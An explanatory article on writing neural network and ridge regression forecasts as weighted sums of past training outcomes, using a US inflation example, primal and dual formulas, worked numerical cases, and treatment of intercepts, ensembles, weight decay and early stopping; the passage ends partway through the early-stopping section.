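# Explaining neural network forecasts by their training observations through the linear final layer

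## What does it mean to explain a forecast by past observations?

Economists usually explain a model's forecast by its inputs. For example, they attribute part of an inflation forecast to oil prices and part to wages, and the parts add up to the forecast. For many models, the forecast can also be written as a weighted sum of past outcomes, with one term for each observation in the training data (the past cases used to fit the model). This works for linear regression and, at least to a close approximation, for most neural networks that predict a quantity. The last step of these networks is usually a linear regression on features that the earlier steps compute.

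Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2025), in *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, trained a neural network on US data up to the end of 2019 and used it to predict consumer price inflation for the third quarter of 2020, just after the first shock of Covid-19. The forecast was far below the 4.5% that followed. An explanation by inputs would list how much the slump in output, the stock market crash and well over a thousand other numbers each raised or lowered the forecast. The explanation by observations lists past quarters and their weights. The first quarter of 2009, near the bottom of the financial crisis, had a weight of over 20%, and the last quarter of 2001 had nearly 10%. Both episodes pulled the forecast down. An economist can dispute the comparison with those periods without knowing how the network works inside, and Goulet Coulombe and colleagues remark that anyone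 with outside information in 2020 could see the risk in the parallel with 2009.

### A network that ends in a regression

A neural network passes its inputs through a series of layers. Each hidden layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple nonlinear function to every sum. The network in the inflation example had three hidden layers of 400 units each, and its nonlinear function was max{0, x}, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. So the last hidden layer produces 400 numbers for each quarter. These are the hidden features. The final layer multiplies each of them by a coefficient and adds up the products:

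ŷ = h₁θ₁ + h₂θ₂ + … + hₘθₘ

Here ŷ is the forecast, h is the row of m hidden features for the new case, and θ is the list of final-layer coefficients. (A constant term can count as one more feature.) The table H of hidden features for the training data has N rows, one for each observation, and m columns, one for each feature.

Training adjusts the coefficients in every layer to reduce the sum of squared errors over the training observations, Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)², where yᵢ is the outcome of observation i. If the earlier layers stay fixed, H is a table of regressors, and finding the final-layer coefficients θ with the smallest squared error is a linear regression of the outcomes on H.

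The data in the example cover 235 training quarters, though, against 400 hidden features. With more columns than rows, least squares has no single answer, because many different sets of coefficients fit equally well. Ridge regression removes the ambiguity with a penalty on large coefficients. It minimises

Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σθₖ²

where λ is a positive number that the analyst chooses. A tiny λ gives something close to least squares. As λ grows, the coefficients shrink towards zero, and if the analyst has first standardised the data to have mean zero, the forecast shrinks towards the historical average. Network training seldom includes exactly this penalty, but common habits such as stopping the training early have a similar effect, which is why a ridge regression can stand in for the final layer.

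### Similarity as an inner product

The inner product links regression to past cases. To compute it for two rows of numbers, one multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. When each row holds one quarter's deviations from an average, the inner product is large and positive if the two quarters were unusual in the same ways, negative if they were unusual in opposite ways, and near zero if their deviations were unrelated.

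The case of a single training observation is enough to show what this does to a forecast. Call its features a, its outcome y and the features of the new case b. The ridge forecast is then w·y, with

w = ⟨b, a⟩ / (⟨a, a⟩ + λ)

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. Suppose there are just two features, output growth and the change in oil prices, both standardised, and that the one past quarter was a slump with cheaper oil, a = (−2, −1). Its inner product with itself is 5.

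| New quarter b | Inner product with a | Weight if λ = 0 | Weight if λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical: (−2, −1) | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Similar: (−1, −2) | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Unrelated: (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite: (2, 1) | −5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Same direction, twice as extreme: (−4, −2) | 10 | 2 | 1 |

An opposite quarter is still informative for a linear model, because the forecast is the past outcome with its sign reversed. In the last row, a quarter twice as extreme as the past one gets a larger weight than an exact repeat, so the weight mixes resemblance with extrapolation. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues note that weights above 1 can arise this way when a model fitted to data from before 2020 forecasts 2020. It is safest to think of the inner product as a kind of similarity that grows with size rather than a distance.

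With many training observations, an inverse matrix replaces the simple division, so each weight also depends on how much the past quarters resemble one another. In a network, the comparison uses hidden features instead of raw inputs, so two quarters count as similar if the earlier layers map them to similar numbers, even if their raw data differ. Features produced by max{0, x} are never negative, so their inner products aren't either, unless the analyst centres the features first. Without centring, any negative weights come from the inverse matrix rather than from quarters that are opposites.

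### Weights and contributions

The full explanation of a forecast has the form

ŷ = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_N y_N

The observation weight wᵢ is the number that multiplies a past outcome yᵢ. Their product, wᵢyᵢ, is the contribution, the amount that the past quarter adds to the forecast or subtracts from it. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compare the weights to a financial portfolio whose assets are past outcomes, and call them "data portfolio weights".

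A past observation can have a large weight but a small contribution. A quarter from the calm decades before the financial crisis may have a large weight because conditions then were like conditions now. But if the outcome in that quarter was close to the historical average, its contribution, measured from that average, is close to zero. Correct charts of the weights and contributions would therefore look different, with a tall bar for that quarter in the first and almost no bar in the second.

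In a plain ridge regression, the weights depend only on the inputs and λ, not on past outcomes. With the same inputs and the same λ, forecasts of inflation and unemployment for the same quarter therefore have identical weights and differ only in the outcomes that the weights multiply. In a network, the weights also depend on past outcomes, because training shapes the hidden features to suit the outcome. Galina Potjagailo of the Bank of England raised a version of this point at a European Central Bank conference, in *Discussion of “Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts”* (2026). She found that the weights were similar across forecast horizons and that the weight series were intuitive in some cases and erratic in others. She found the contributions more informative.

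### Many inputs, few quarters

Explaining a forecast by its inputs is well established, but explaining it by observations is useful mostly because macroeconomic data can have many more regressors than observations. Slides by Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2026) for the same conference describe a dataset of 245 quarterly series, which become 1,732 regressors with four lags of each and moving averages over two, four and eight quarters. The training sample, from the second quarter of 1961 to the end of 2019, has 235 quarters. An explanation by inputs therefore has about seven times as many terms as an explanation by observations.

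Having many inputs is more of a problem because they are related to each other. If ten inputs are copies of the same signal, ridge regression gives each a tenth of the coefficient that a single copy would get (ignoring a small effect of the penalty), because the penalty is smaller for ten small coefficients than for one large one. The signal matters as much as before, but no individual input seems to matter much. Industrial production, payrolls and capacity utilisation are not exact copies, but they move together closely enough in a recession for the same thing to happen.

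Regression coefficients are also hard to interpret. A coefficient is supposed to be the effect of changing one input while the others stay the same. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues ask what such a change could mean with 150 correlated variables. For some of the 1,732 regressors it is impossible, because a two-quarter average cannot change while both of its quarters stay the same.

Newer attribution methods have the same limitation. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs, and LIME fits a simple linear model around one prediction. Both produce a list with one number per input. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues argue that such lists become less informative when no small group of inputs dominates. They add that studies of macroeconomic data often produce long importance rankings in which no input stands out and the implied uncertainty is wide.

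An analyst can shorten the list by selecting variables in advance, grouping them, or compressing them into a few statistical factors. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues are sceptical of most of this. They argue that automatic selection makes sense only if few variables matter, which is doubtful in macroeconomics, and that interpreting factors requires untestable assumptions. These objections are fair, but input explanations are still useful when a few inputs dominate, because the forecast can then be understood without a list of past quarters. For example, in *LGB+*, a paper on a forecasting method that combines decision trees with linear terms, Goulet Coulombe (2026) found that new claims for unemployment benefit predict the unemployment rate almost mechanically, and that building permits do much the same for housing starts.

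When no input stands out, the list of 235 quarters is not only shorter than the list of inputs but also easier to read, because the quarters come in order and economists know what happened in each. Neighbouring quarters resemble each other, so the weight on an episode such as the first oil crisis spreads over several quarters, just as the weight on a signal spreads over correlated inputs. But those quarters sit side by side on a chart, and their contributions add up to the contribution of the whole episode. A running total of the contributions from the first quarter to the last ends at the forecast.

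It also suits the way people in central banks already argue. *Explaining Machine Learning-Based Forecasts Through Historical Analogies* (Goulet Coulombe, Klieber and Göbel, 2025), a short brief for a policy audience, points out that debates about the economy often depend on which past episode the present most resembles. Potjagailo agreed. Her example, from March 2026, was whether to compare the rise in oil prices caused by the war in Iran with the 1970s, 2022 or some other period. But she cautioned that the weights identify which past episodes matter to a forecast without showing why they matter. To find out which features make 2009 resemble 2020, an analyst still has to look at the inputs. She concluded that the method complements coefficients and Shapley values (the basis of SHAP) and does not replace them, which seems right.

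The advantage disappears when the observations are too many to look at or too unfamiliar to mean anything. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues write that the route "leads nowhere" in some settings, such as large cross-sectional datasets, which have many units observed at about the same time. A bank, for example, might predict losses on a loan from the records of 100,000 earlier borrowers. The algebra still works, but it yields 100,000 weights, most of them presumably tiny. The borrowers have no natural order, so the weights cannot be plotted as a series or averaged over neighbours. And hardly anyone can say anything about an individual borrower, whereas any economist can say something about 1974.

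### Where the idea came from

The mathematics is much older than this use of it. In 1971 George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba published an early form of what became the representer theorem. Roughly, the theorem shows that when a function is chosen from a broad family to fit N data points, with a penalty for complexity, the best choice is a sum of N similarity terms, one for each data point. This holds however many parameters the family has, even infinitely many. Kimeldorf and Wahba dealt with squared errors, and *A Generalized Representer Theorem* (Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola, 2001) extended the result to other measures of error and a wider class of penalties.

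The theorem expresses the forecast as a sum of similarities, each multiplied by a coefficient called the representer value. With squared errors and a ridge penalty, the representer values are themselves weighted sums of the past outcomes, so regrouping the terms turns the forecast into a weighted sum of those outcomes, whose weights are the observation weights.

Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk (1998), in *Ridge Regression Learning Algorithm in Dual Variables*, had meanwhile worked out the corresponding dual form of ridge regression. In optimisation, a dual is a second formulation of the same problem, which here has one unknown per observation instead of one per input. They wanted to fit nonlinear relationships through very large sets of features without having to handle a coefficient for each feature. They and most of their successors used the dual form to save computation.

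In a December 2024 preprint, Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2024) used the same formula to interpret forecasts. Other researchers had already expressed the predictions of some tree-based models as weighted sums of training outcomes. The preprint brought these models together with ridge regression and added a way to get the weights from a neural network with little computation. Austria's central bank issued the paper in its working paper series in March 2025, with a nontechnical summary. Goulet Coulombe (2025) has since extended the idea in *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism*, showing that least-squares predictions have the form of a restricted attention module, the component of large language models that weights pieces of text by inner products.

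The paper had probably not been published in a journal by the spring of 2026. The authors presented it at the European Central Bank on 24 March, where Potjagailo ended her discussion by saying she looked forward to the final version. In May, Goulet Coulombe was still citing the 2024 preprint.

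## How does a linear final layer turn a forecast into a sum over training observations?

The forecast of a network with a linear final layer is hθ, where h is the vector of hidden features for the new case and θ is the vector of final-layer coefficients. Past outcomes affect the forecast through θ, which is fitted to them during training. To get a sum over training observations, we have to write θ in terms of those outcomes.

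This is easy if the earlier layers stay fixed, because H is then an ordinary table of regressors. In *Post Training in Deep Learning*, Moreau and Audiffren (2016) trained a network normally, then froze every layer except the last and refitted the last one with a ridge penalty. In *Closed-Form Last Layer Optimization*, Galashov, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) calculate the final layer from a formula throughout training, while the earlier layers improve in small steps. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues treat ordinary training as if it alternated between finding the best final layer for the current features and improving the features for the current final layer. Ordinary training often stops before it reaches that optimum, so its θ is only close to the ridge solution. The algebra below is for the ridge solution itself.

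### The primal formula

Let y be the column of N training outcomes, and let ‖·‖² stand for a sum of squares. Ridge regression minimises

‖y − Hθ‖² + λ‖θ‖²

At the minimum, a small change in any coefficient has no first-order effect on this total, so the derivative is zero:

−2Hᵀ(y − Hθ) + 2λθ = 0

Here Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped. Collecting the terms in θ gives (HᵀH + λI)θ = Hᵀy, where I is the identity matrix, and so

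θ = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy

HᵀH has one row and one column per feature, so it is 400 × 400 in the inflation network. Kalnishkan (2009) shows in *An Introduction to Kernel Methods* that adding λI to HᵀH with a positive λ always makes the matrix invertible, so the solution exists and is unique.

The forecast is then

ŷ = hθ = h(HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy = wy, with w = h(HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀ

This is the primal formula for the weights, and it only changes the order of multiplication. Multiplying from the right gives the coefficients and then the forecast. Multiplying from the left instead gives a row of N observation weights, which then multiply the outcomes. This reordering works because y appears only once, at the far right, which depends on using squared error.

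If a network predicts several outcomes from the same hidden features, each new case has one set of observation weights that applies to all the outcomes. This is because the outcomes still enter only as a multiplier in the formula that Galashov and colleagues give for such networks.

### The dual formula

The same condition for the minimum leads to a formula in terms of cases instead of features. Dividing it by 2 and rearranging gives λθ = Hᵀ(y − Hθ). So θ is a weighted sum of the rows of H:

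θ = Hᵀα, with α = (y − Hθ)/λ

Each number in α, called a representer value, is the model's error on the corresponding training observation divided by λ. Saunders and colleagues derived the same proportionality with Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for optimisation under constraints. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues explain that in the dual, one solves for the errors and deduces the coefficients from them, whereas one usually does the reverse.

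To do that, substitute Hᵀα for θ in the definition of α. This gives λα = y − HHᵀα. Since HHᵀ is the kernel matrix K, we have (K + λI)α = y, and the forecast becomes

ŷ = hHᵀα = hHᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y, so w = hHᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹

The two formulas for w are equal, not just similar. Multiplying out shows that (HᵀH + λI)Hᵀ and Hᵀ(HHᵀ + λI) are both HᵀHHᵀ + λHᵀ, and moving each bracket to the other side as an inverse gives

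(HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀ = Hᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹

*Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026), a paper on tree-based models, proves the identity this way. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) calls it the push-through identity and treats it as a corollary of the matrix inversion lemma, also known as the Woodbury identity. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use the lemma directly.

### What the two factors do

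The first factor of the dual formula, hHᵀ, is a row of N inner products, one between the new case and each training case. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues call these "plain proximities". The second factor, (K + λI)⁻¹, which they call the "proximity denominator", corrects for similarity among the training cases.

Duplicates show why a correction is necessary. Suppose the new quarter exactly repeats a past one whose inner product with itself is 5, and λ is also 5. If the past quarter is the only observation, its weight is 5/(5 + 5) = 0.5. If the data contain it twice, each copy has a weight of 5/(10 + 5), or one third. The total rises to two thirds because there is more evidence against the same penalty, but it doesn't double. Neighbouring quarters in a long recession are similar but not identical, and the inverse matrix discounts them in much the same way.

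The primal formula makes the corresponding correction for overlap between features. Goulet Coulombe points out that if two predictors are almost perfectly correlated, a raw inner product counts the same information twice. The inverse of HᵀH + λI largely removes this double counting. By the identity above, this correction yields the same weights as the correction for overlap between cases.

### Three observations worked in full

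Take a network with two hidden features and three training observations:

| Observation | Hidden features | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 4 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 5 |

Let λ = 1 and let the new case be h = (2, 0). Semicolons separate the rows of a matrix.

For the primal formula, HᵀH = [2, 1; 1, 2], so HᵀH + λI = [3, 1; 1, 3], and its inverse is ⅛[3, −1; −1, 3]. Hᵀy is (2 + 5, 4 + 5) = (7, 9). The coefficients are

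θ = ⅛(3·7 − 9, −7 + 3·9) = (1.5, 2.5)

and the forecast is 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 2.5 = 3.

Multiplying h by the inverse gives the row (0.75, −0.25). Each observation's weight is the inner product of this row with that observation's features: 0.75 for observation 1, −0.25 for observation 2, and 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for observation 3.

For the dual formula, the inner products of the new case with the three observations are hHᵀ = (2, 0, 2). The kernel matrix is K = [1, 0, 1; 0, 1, 1; 1, 1, 2]. Adding 1 along the diagonal and inverting gives

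(K + λI)⁻¹ = ⅛[5, 1, −2; 1, 5, −2; −2, −2, 4]

and therefore

w = ⅛(10 − 4, 2 − 4, −4 + 8) = (0.75, −0.25, 0.5)

| Observation | Inner product with new case | Weight | Outcome | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Sum | | 1 | | 3 |

Observation 2 shares no features with the new case, but it lowers the forecast by 1 because of observation 3. Observation 3 has the first feature, like the new case, but also has the second, which the new case lacks. Subtracting some of observation 2 removes part of the second feature that observation 3 brings in.

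This can be made precise. The weights are themselves the solution of a ridge regression, one that tries to rebuild the new case out of the training cases. They minimise

‖h − wH‖² + λ‖w‖²

and setting the derivative to zero gives the dual formula again. In the example, the weighted sum of the training features is 0.75(1, 0) − 0.25(0, 1) + 0.5(1, 1) = (1.25, 0.25), some way short of the target (2, 0), because the penalty makes large weights expensive. Other values of λ change the compromise:

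| λ | Weights | Rebuilt case | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33, −0.67, 0.67 | (2, 0) | 3.33 |
| 1 | 0.75, −0.25, 0.5 | (1.25, 0.25) | 3 |
| 10 | 0.17, −0.01, 0.15 | (0.32, 0.14) | 1.05 |

With no penalty, the rebuilt case matches the new one exactly. K then has no inverse, because there are three observations but only two features, but Goulet Coulombe and colleagues note that a generalised inverse can replace it. With a heavy penalty, λI is much larger than K, and the weights approach the plain inner products divided by λ. The weights on observations 1 and 3 become nearly equal, and observation 2 almost drops out. So λ controls both the overall size of the weights and how much the formula corrects for overlap between the training cases.

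### Angle, length and the penalty

With a single training observation there is no overlap to correct for, and the weight depends on just three things. Let a be the features of the past case and γ the angle between a and h. The inner product is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle, so

w = cos γ × (‖h‖/‖a‖) × ‖a‖²/(‖a‖² + λ)

The cosine measures how similar the pattern of features is in the two cases, regardless of size, and the ratio of lengths measures how extreme the new case is compared with the old one. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues recommend using the raw weights to explain a forecast, because they produce it. To compare similarity across forecasts for different dates, they suggest removing the effect of length, because the length of h changes from date to date while the training cases stay the same.

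The last factor is the penalty, which reduces the weight of short training cases more than that of long ones. Suppose again that the new case exactly repeats the past one and that λ is 5. A past case of squared length 5 has a weight of 0.5, as before, but one of squared length 0.05 has a weight of only about 0.01. A quarter in which every feature was close to zero provides little information about the coefficients, and even a small penalty outweighs it.

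### A chosen kernel and a learned one

The dual formula uses the features only through inner products. An analyst can therefore skip the features and supply a kernel, a function that calculates the similarity of two cases directly from their raw inputs. This method is called kernel ridge regression. For cases with two inputs, Saunders and colleagues give the example of adding 1 to the inner product of the raw inputs and squaring the result. This equals an inner product of six features: the squares of both inputs, their product, the inputs themselves and a constant, with suitable scaling. By their count, a polynomial kernel of degree five replaced 371,293 coefficients in their test on Boston house prices, which had 13 inputs and only 506 cases.

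A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), where x and x′ are the raw inputs of the two cases. It equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards zero as they move apart, more slowly when the bandwidth σ is larger. With a small bandwidth, only close neighbours count as very similar, so the weights tend to concentrate on a few observations. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues warn that the kernel and its settings can matter a lot in short macroeconomic samples. They choose them by cross-validation, which tests each setting on data left out of the fit.

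The same formula for w applies to a network, with K built from the network's hidden features. Moreau and Audiffren define the kernel of a trained network as the inner product of the features that its earlier layers compute, and show that with squared error the final layer reduces to kernel ridge regression. Theorists call this kernel the conjugate kernel. *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression* (2023) explains that it is important because the network's output is linear in those features.

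The two methods differ in where the kernel comes from. In kernel ridge regression, past outcomes influence the kernel only through a few settings, such as σ. In the inflation network, which has 1,732 inputs and three hidden layers of 400 units, they influence it through about a million coefficients in the earlier layers. If an analyst raises one past outcome by 1 and keeps the kernel fixed, the forecast changes by exactly that observation's weight. In a network, this holds only if the earlier layers stay fixed, because retraining the whole network would change the features and therefore all the weights.

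Learning the kernel can improve the forecasts because, according to *A Geometrical Analysis of Kernel Ridge Regression and its Applications* (2024), learned features can align with the function to be predicted. The paper cites a theorem that, under certain conditions, taking one large enough training step and then running ridge regression on the new features gives a smaller error than any kernel based on inner products of the raw inputs, however well tuned.

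But training does not always help much. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) studies networks without the nonlinear function between layers. In the limit it analyses, one training step followed by ridge regression multiplies the original ridge forecast by the same constant for every new case. If λ is zero, the constant is 1 and the forecasts don't change. The benefit of a learned kernel thus seems to depend on the nonlinear function, at least this early in training.

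### The intercept

Most regressions include an intercept, a constant that the model adds to every forecast, but the formulas so far have none. Without an intercept, a new case whose hidden features are all zero has zero similarity to every training observation, so its weights and its forecast are all zero.

The easiest remedy is to add a feature that equals 1 for every case. Saunders and colleagues mention it as a minor change, and Galashov and colleagues found that it always improved performance in their experiments. The extra feature adds 1 to every inner product in the dual formula, but the penalty then also applies to the intercept and pulls it towards zero.

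Many analysts prefer not to penalise the intercept, and the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) leaves it out of the ridge penalty. Groenen and Greenacre (2025), in *Interpretable Kernels*, show how to do this by centring: subtract from each feature its training average, which amounts to centring both the rows and the columns of K. With h̄ for the average training features and H_c for the centred table, the weights become

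wᵢ = 1/N + vᵢ, where v = (h − h̄)H_cᵀ(H_cH_cᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Each observation starts with an equal share of the weight, which alone would make the forecast the historical average. The vᵢ then move weight towards some observations and away from others. Every column of H_c sums to zero, so the vᵢ do too, and the weights always sum to one. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls this property "mass-preserving".

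For the three observations above, with λ = 1 and a new case of (0, 0), the treatment of the intercept makes a large difference:

| Intercept | Weights | Sum | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant feature, penalised | 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Unpenalised | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 3 |

All three treatments give the same weights for the earlier new case, (2, 0). Those weights already happen to sum to one, so the intercept does not change them.

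Goulet Coulombe and colleagues avoid the issue in plain ridge regression by standardising inputs and outcomes beforehand. This is not quite enough in a network, because centred inputs don't produce centred hidden features, especially when the activation function is max{0, x}. If only the outcomes are centred, the formula splits up the difference between the forecast and the historical average, and the weights can sum to any number. If they sum to 0.8, the remaining 0.2 is in effect a weight on the historical average, spread equally over all the training observations.

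Leverage is the sum of the weights. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues write that in linear models with an intercept this sum is exactly one for training cases but can vary for new ones. By the formula above, however, it is also one for new cases if the intercept is unpenalised. A different sum means that the intercept is missing or penalised, so analysts should check how a model treats the intercept before they interpret its leverage in economic terms.

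### Averaging several networks

Training starts from random coefficients, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Forecasters usually train several and average their forecasts. If network b has the weights w_b, the average over B networks is

ŷ = (1/B)(w₁y + w₂y + … + w_By) = [(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_B)/B] y

The ensemble's weights are therefore the average of its members' weights. The same is true of the contributions.

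Goulet Coulombe and colleagues train 30 networks, each on a different subsample of the data. The weights must be calculated separately for each network and then averaged. Averaging the networks' feature tables instead would be meaningless, because hidden feature 7 in one network has no particular relation to hidden feature 7 in another. The weights can be averaged because they belong to quarters, which are the same in every network. If a network's subsample leaves out a quarter, that quarter has a weight of zero in that network, and the average includes the zero.

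Suppose that a second network is trained without observation 2, and that its weights for the same new case as in the worked example are 0.25, 0 and 0.75. Its forecast is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 5 = 4.25, and the average of the two networks' forecasts is 3.625. The average weights are 0.5, −0.125 and 0.625, which give contributions of 1, −0.5 and 3.125. These also add up to 3.625.

Averaging can hide disagreement between networks, though. If half of the networks put most of their weight on 1974 and the other half on 2009, the ensemble appears to draw on both episodes, although no single network does. An analyst who keeps each network's weights can distinguish this case from an ensemble in which every network uses both.

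## When is the decomposition exact?

Ridge regression satisfies ŷ = wy exactly. A network does so only if its trained final-layer coefficients equal the ridge regression solution, in which case the weights explain the network's own forecast. Otherwise, the analyst can refit the final layer by ridge regression and use the refitted model's forecast, which satisfies the identity exactly. Alternatively, the analyst can leave the network unchanged and run an auxiliary ridge regression on its hidden features to get the weights. Applying those weights to the training outcomes gives the auxiliary regression's forecast, which differs from the network's by the replication error.

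Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use an auxiliary regression. They write "≅" instead of "=" between the network's forecast and the ridge formula, because forecasters don't normally refit the final layer. They still use "≅" in their slides from March 2026.

### The optimality condition

For any trained network and any λ, the analyst can compute

g = Hᵀ(y − Hθ) − λθ

This is the derivative of the ridge objective divided by −2. It has one entry per hidden feature, and all the entries are zero at the ridge solution. Rearranging gives (HᵀH + λI)θ = Hᵀy − g, and therefore

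ŷ = hθ = wy − h(HᵀH + λI)⁻¹g

The last term, including its minus sign, is the replication error. It is easy to calculate, and an analyst can add it to a chart of contributions as another bar so that the bars sum to the network's actual forecast.

In the three-observation example, with λ = 1 and the new case (2, 0), the ridge coefficients were (1.5, 2.5) and the forecast was 3. Suppose training stops slightly early, with coefficients (1.4, 2.4). Then g = (0.4, 0.4), and h(HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ is (0.75, −0.25), as before. The remainder is 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the network's forecast is 3 − 0.2 = 2.8.

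A small g can still produce a large error. If the training cases hardly vary along some combination of features, the inverse divides g by little more than λ in that direction. With λ = 0.0001, a g of 0.0001 then moves the forecast by about one unit for each unit of that combination in the new case.

The condition concerns only the final layer. With the earlier layers fixed, the ridge solution is unique, so the decomposition is exact whenever g is zero, even if the earlier layers are far from their best values. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues describe the exact case as a network that reaches its global minimum without early stopping, which is a stronger condition than necessary.

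The condition can also be tested without new cases. If g is zero, the 400 entries of Hᵀ(y − Hθ) plotted against the 400 coefficients fall on a straight line through the origin with slope λ. If the points scatter widely, no single λ describes the final layer.

Training does not push boosted trees towards this condition. Their forecast is also a sum of features, one for each tree, all multiplied by the same learning rate, but the algorithm adds the trees one at a time and never adjusts the coefficients jointly. When Goulet Coulombe and colleagues imitated such models with a ridge regression on the trees' outputs, the accuracy was only sometimes satisfactory, so they use a different, exact method for boosted trees.

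### Refitting instead of imitating

Refitting the final layer, as Moreau and Audiffren did, removes the replication error by changing the forecast. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues note that refitting would let a forecaster choose λ by cross-validation, but they leave open whether the refitted forecasts would be better.

However, cross-validating only the final layer tends to choose too small a penalty. The earlier layers have already adapted to the outcomes that each round leaves out, so the features look more useful than they are. A fairer test would use quarters excluded from the network's training.

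If a central bank has already published the original forecast, the refitted model's weights explain the refitted forecast rather than the published one. For a new forecasting system, refitting seems the cleaner choice, as long as it doesn't make the forecasts worse.

### From weight decay to λ

Some networks have an explicit penalty called weight decay ("weights" here means the network's coefficients, not observation weights). In its coupled form, the software adds d times each coefficient to the gradient, the vector of derivatives that training follows downhill. If the loss is the mean squared error, the gradient for the final layer is zero when

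−(2/N)Hᵀ(y − Hθ) + dθ = 0

Multiplying by N/2 gives the ridge condition with λ = Nd/2. For 235 quarters and d = 0.01, λ is about 1.2. If the software halves the squared errors, λ is Nd instead.

Conventions for λ also vary. The forecasting package macroforecast multiplies λ by the number of observations in its ridge formula by default, but not in its kernel ridge formula. With 235 quarters, setting λ to 0.01 gives a penalty of 2.35 in the ridge formula and 0.01 in the kernel ridge formula, so the two produce different weights even when the kernel is an ordinary inner product. The weights also depend on the scale of the features. Doubling every hidden feature quadruples K, so λ must also quadruple to keep the weights unchanged.

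Decoupled weight decay instead shrinks each coefficient directly, in a separate step from the gradient update. Plain stochastic gradient descent updates the coefficients using the gradient from a random batch of data. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) shows that, for this method, decoupled weight decay is equivalent to adding an L2 (ridge) penalty to the loss. But *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that the equivalence fails for stochastic gradient descent with momentum and for Adam.

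Adam is a popular training method that divides the gradient for each coefficient by a running measure of its recent size. Coupled decay goes through the same division, so if training settles, it still settles where the ridge condition holds. Decoupled decay, the version in AdamW, skips the division. Write s_k for the divisor of coefficient k. Training then comes to rest where the gradient of the loss equals −d·s_k·θ_k, which for mean squared error is a ridge condition with a separate penalty for each coefficient:

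λ_k = N·d·s_k/2

*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), which introduced AdamW, proves that weight decay and an L2 penalty differ for adaptive methods such as Adam, which divide each coefficient's gradient by a separate number. The paper also shows that weight decay is equivalent to an L2 penalty scaled separately for each coefficient when these divisors stay fixed. For given divisors, the forecast can still be written as a sum over past outcomes, but an auxiliary regression with one λ for all coefficients won't recover that sum.

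When every step uses the full dataset, the penalty has almost no effect. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) shows that if AdamW converges in this setting, it reaches a point that satisfies the optimality conditions for minimising the original loss with no coefficient larger than 1/d in absolute value. With d = 0.01 the limit is 100, which final-layer coefficients are unlikely to reach if the data are standardised. If none reaches it, the final layer satisfies the optimality conditions for ordinary least squares.

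*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) also accounts for ε, the tiny constant that Adam adds to its divisors. For coefficients far below the limit, the result is an L2 penalty with strength proportional to ε times d. If ε is 10⁻⁸, a common setting, the λ of 1.2 from the earlier calculation becomes about 10⁻⁸, so an analyst who converts AdamW's decay setting with the formula for coupled decay can be wrong by a factor of a hundred million.

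None of these conversions gives a λ for the inflation network, because Goulet Coulombe and colleagues trained it with standard Adam and list no weight decay. Its λ has to approximate the combined effect of early stopping, dropout and whatever else kept the final layer from reaching the least-squares solution.

### Early stopping as an approximate penalty

Gradient descent starts from small coefficients and moves them towards the least-squares solution, so stopping early leaves them smaller, much as ridge regression does. The resemblance is easiest to work out when the final layer starts from zero and the features stay fixed.

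First, divide the hidden features into uncorrelated combinations, and let s be the average squared value of one combination over the training cases. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, treat gradient descent as a continuous movement. After time t, the coefficient on the combination has covered a share 1 − e^(−st) of the distance from zero to its least-squares value. In ridge regression, the share is s/(s + λ/N). Ali and colleagues compare the two methods by setting λ/N equal to 1/t:

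| s × t | Share reached by early stopping | Share reached by ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 9% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 75% |
| 10 | 100% | 91% |

Ridge regression and early stopping both largely fit the combinations of features that vary a lot in the training data and fit little of those that hardly vary. The difference is sharper with early stopping, and Ali and colleagues point out that no choice of λ makes ridge regression fit the same share of every combination as early stopping does. They also show that early stopping is exactly equivalent to a ridge regression in which each combination has its own penalty, s/(e^(st) − 1), which is about 1/t for combinations that vary little and almost zero for those that vary a lot.

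It follows that an early-stopped final layer has exact observation weights of its own. They are

w = h(HᵀH)⁺(I − exp(−tHᵀH/N))Hᵀ

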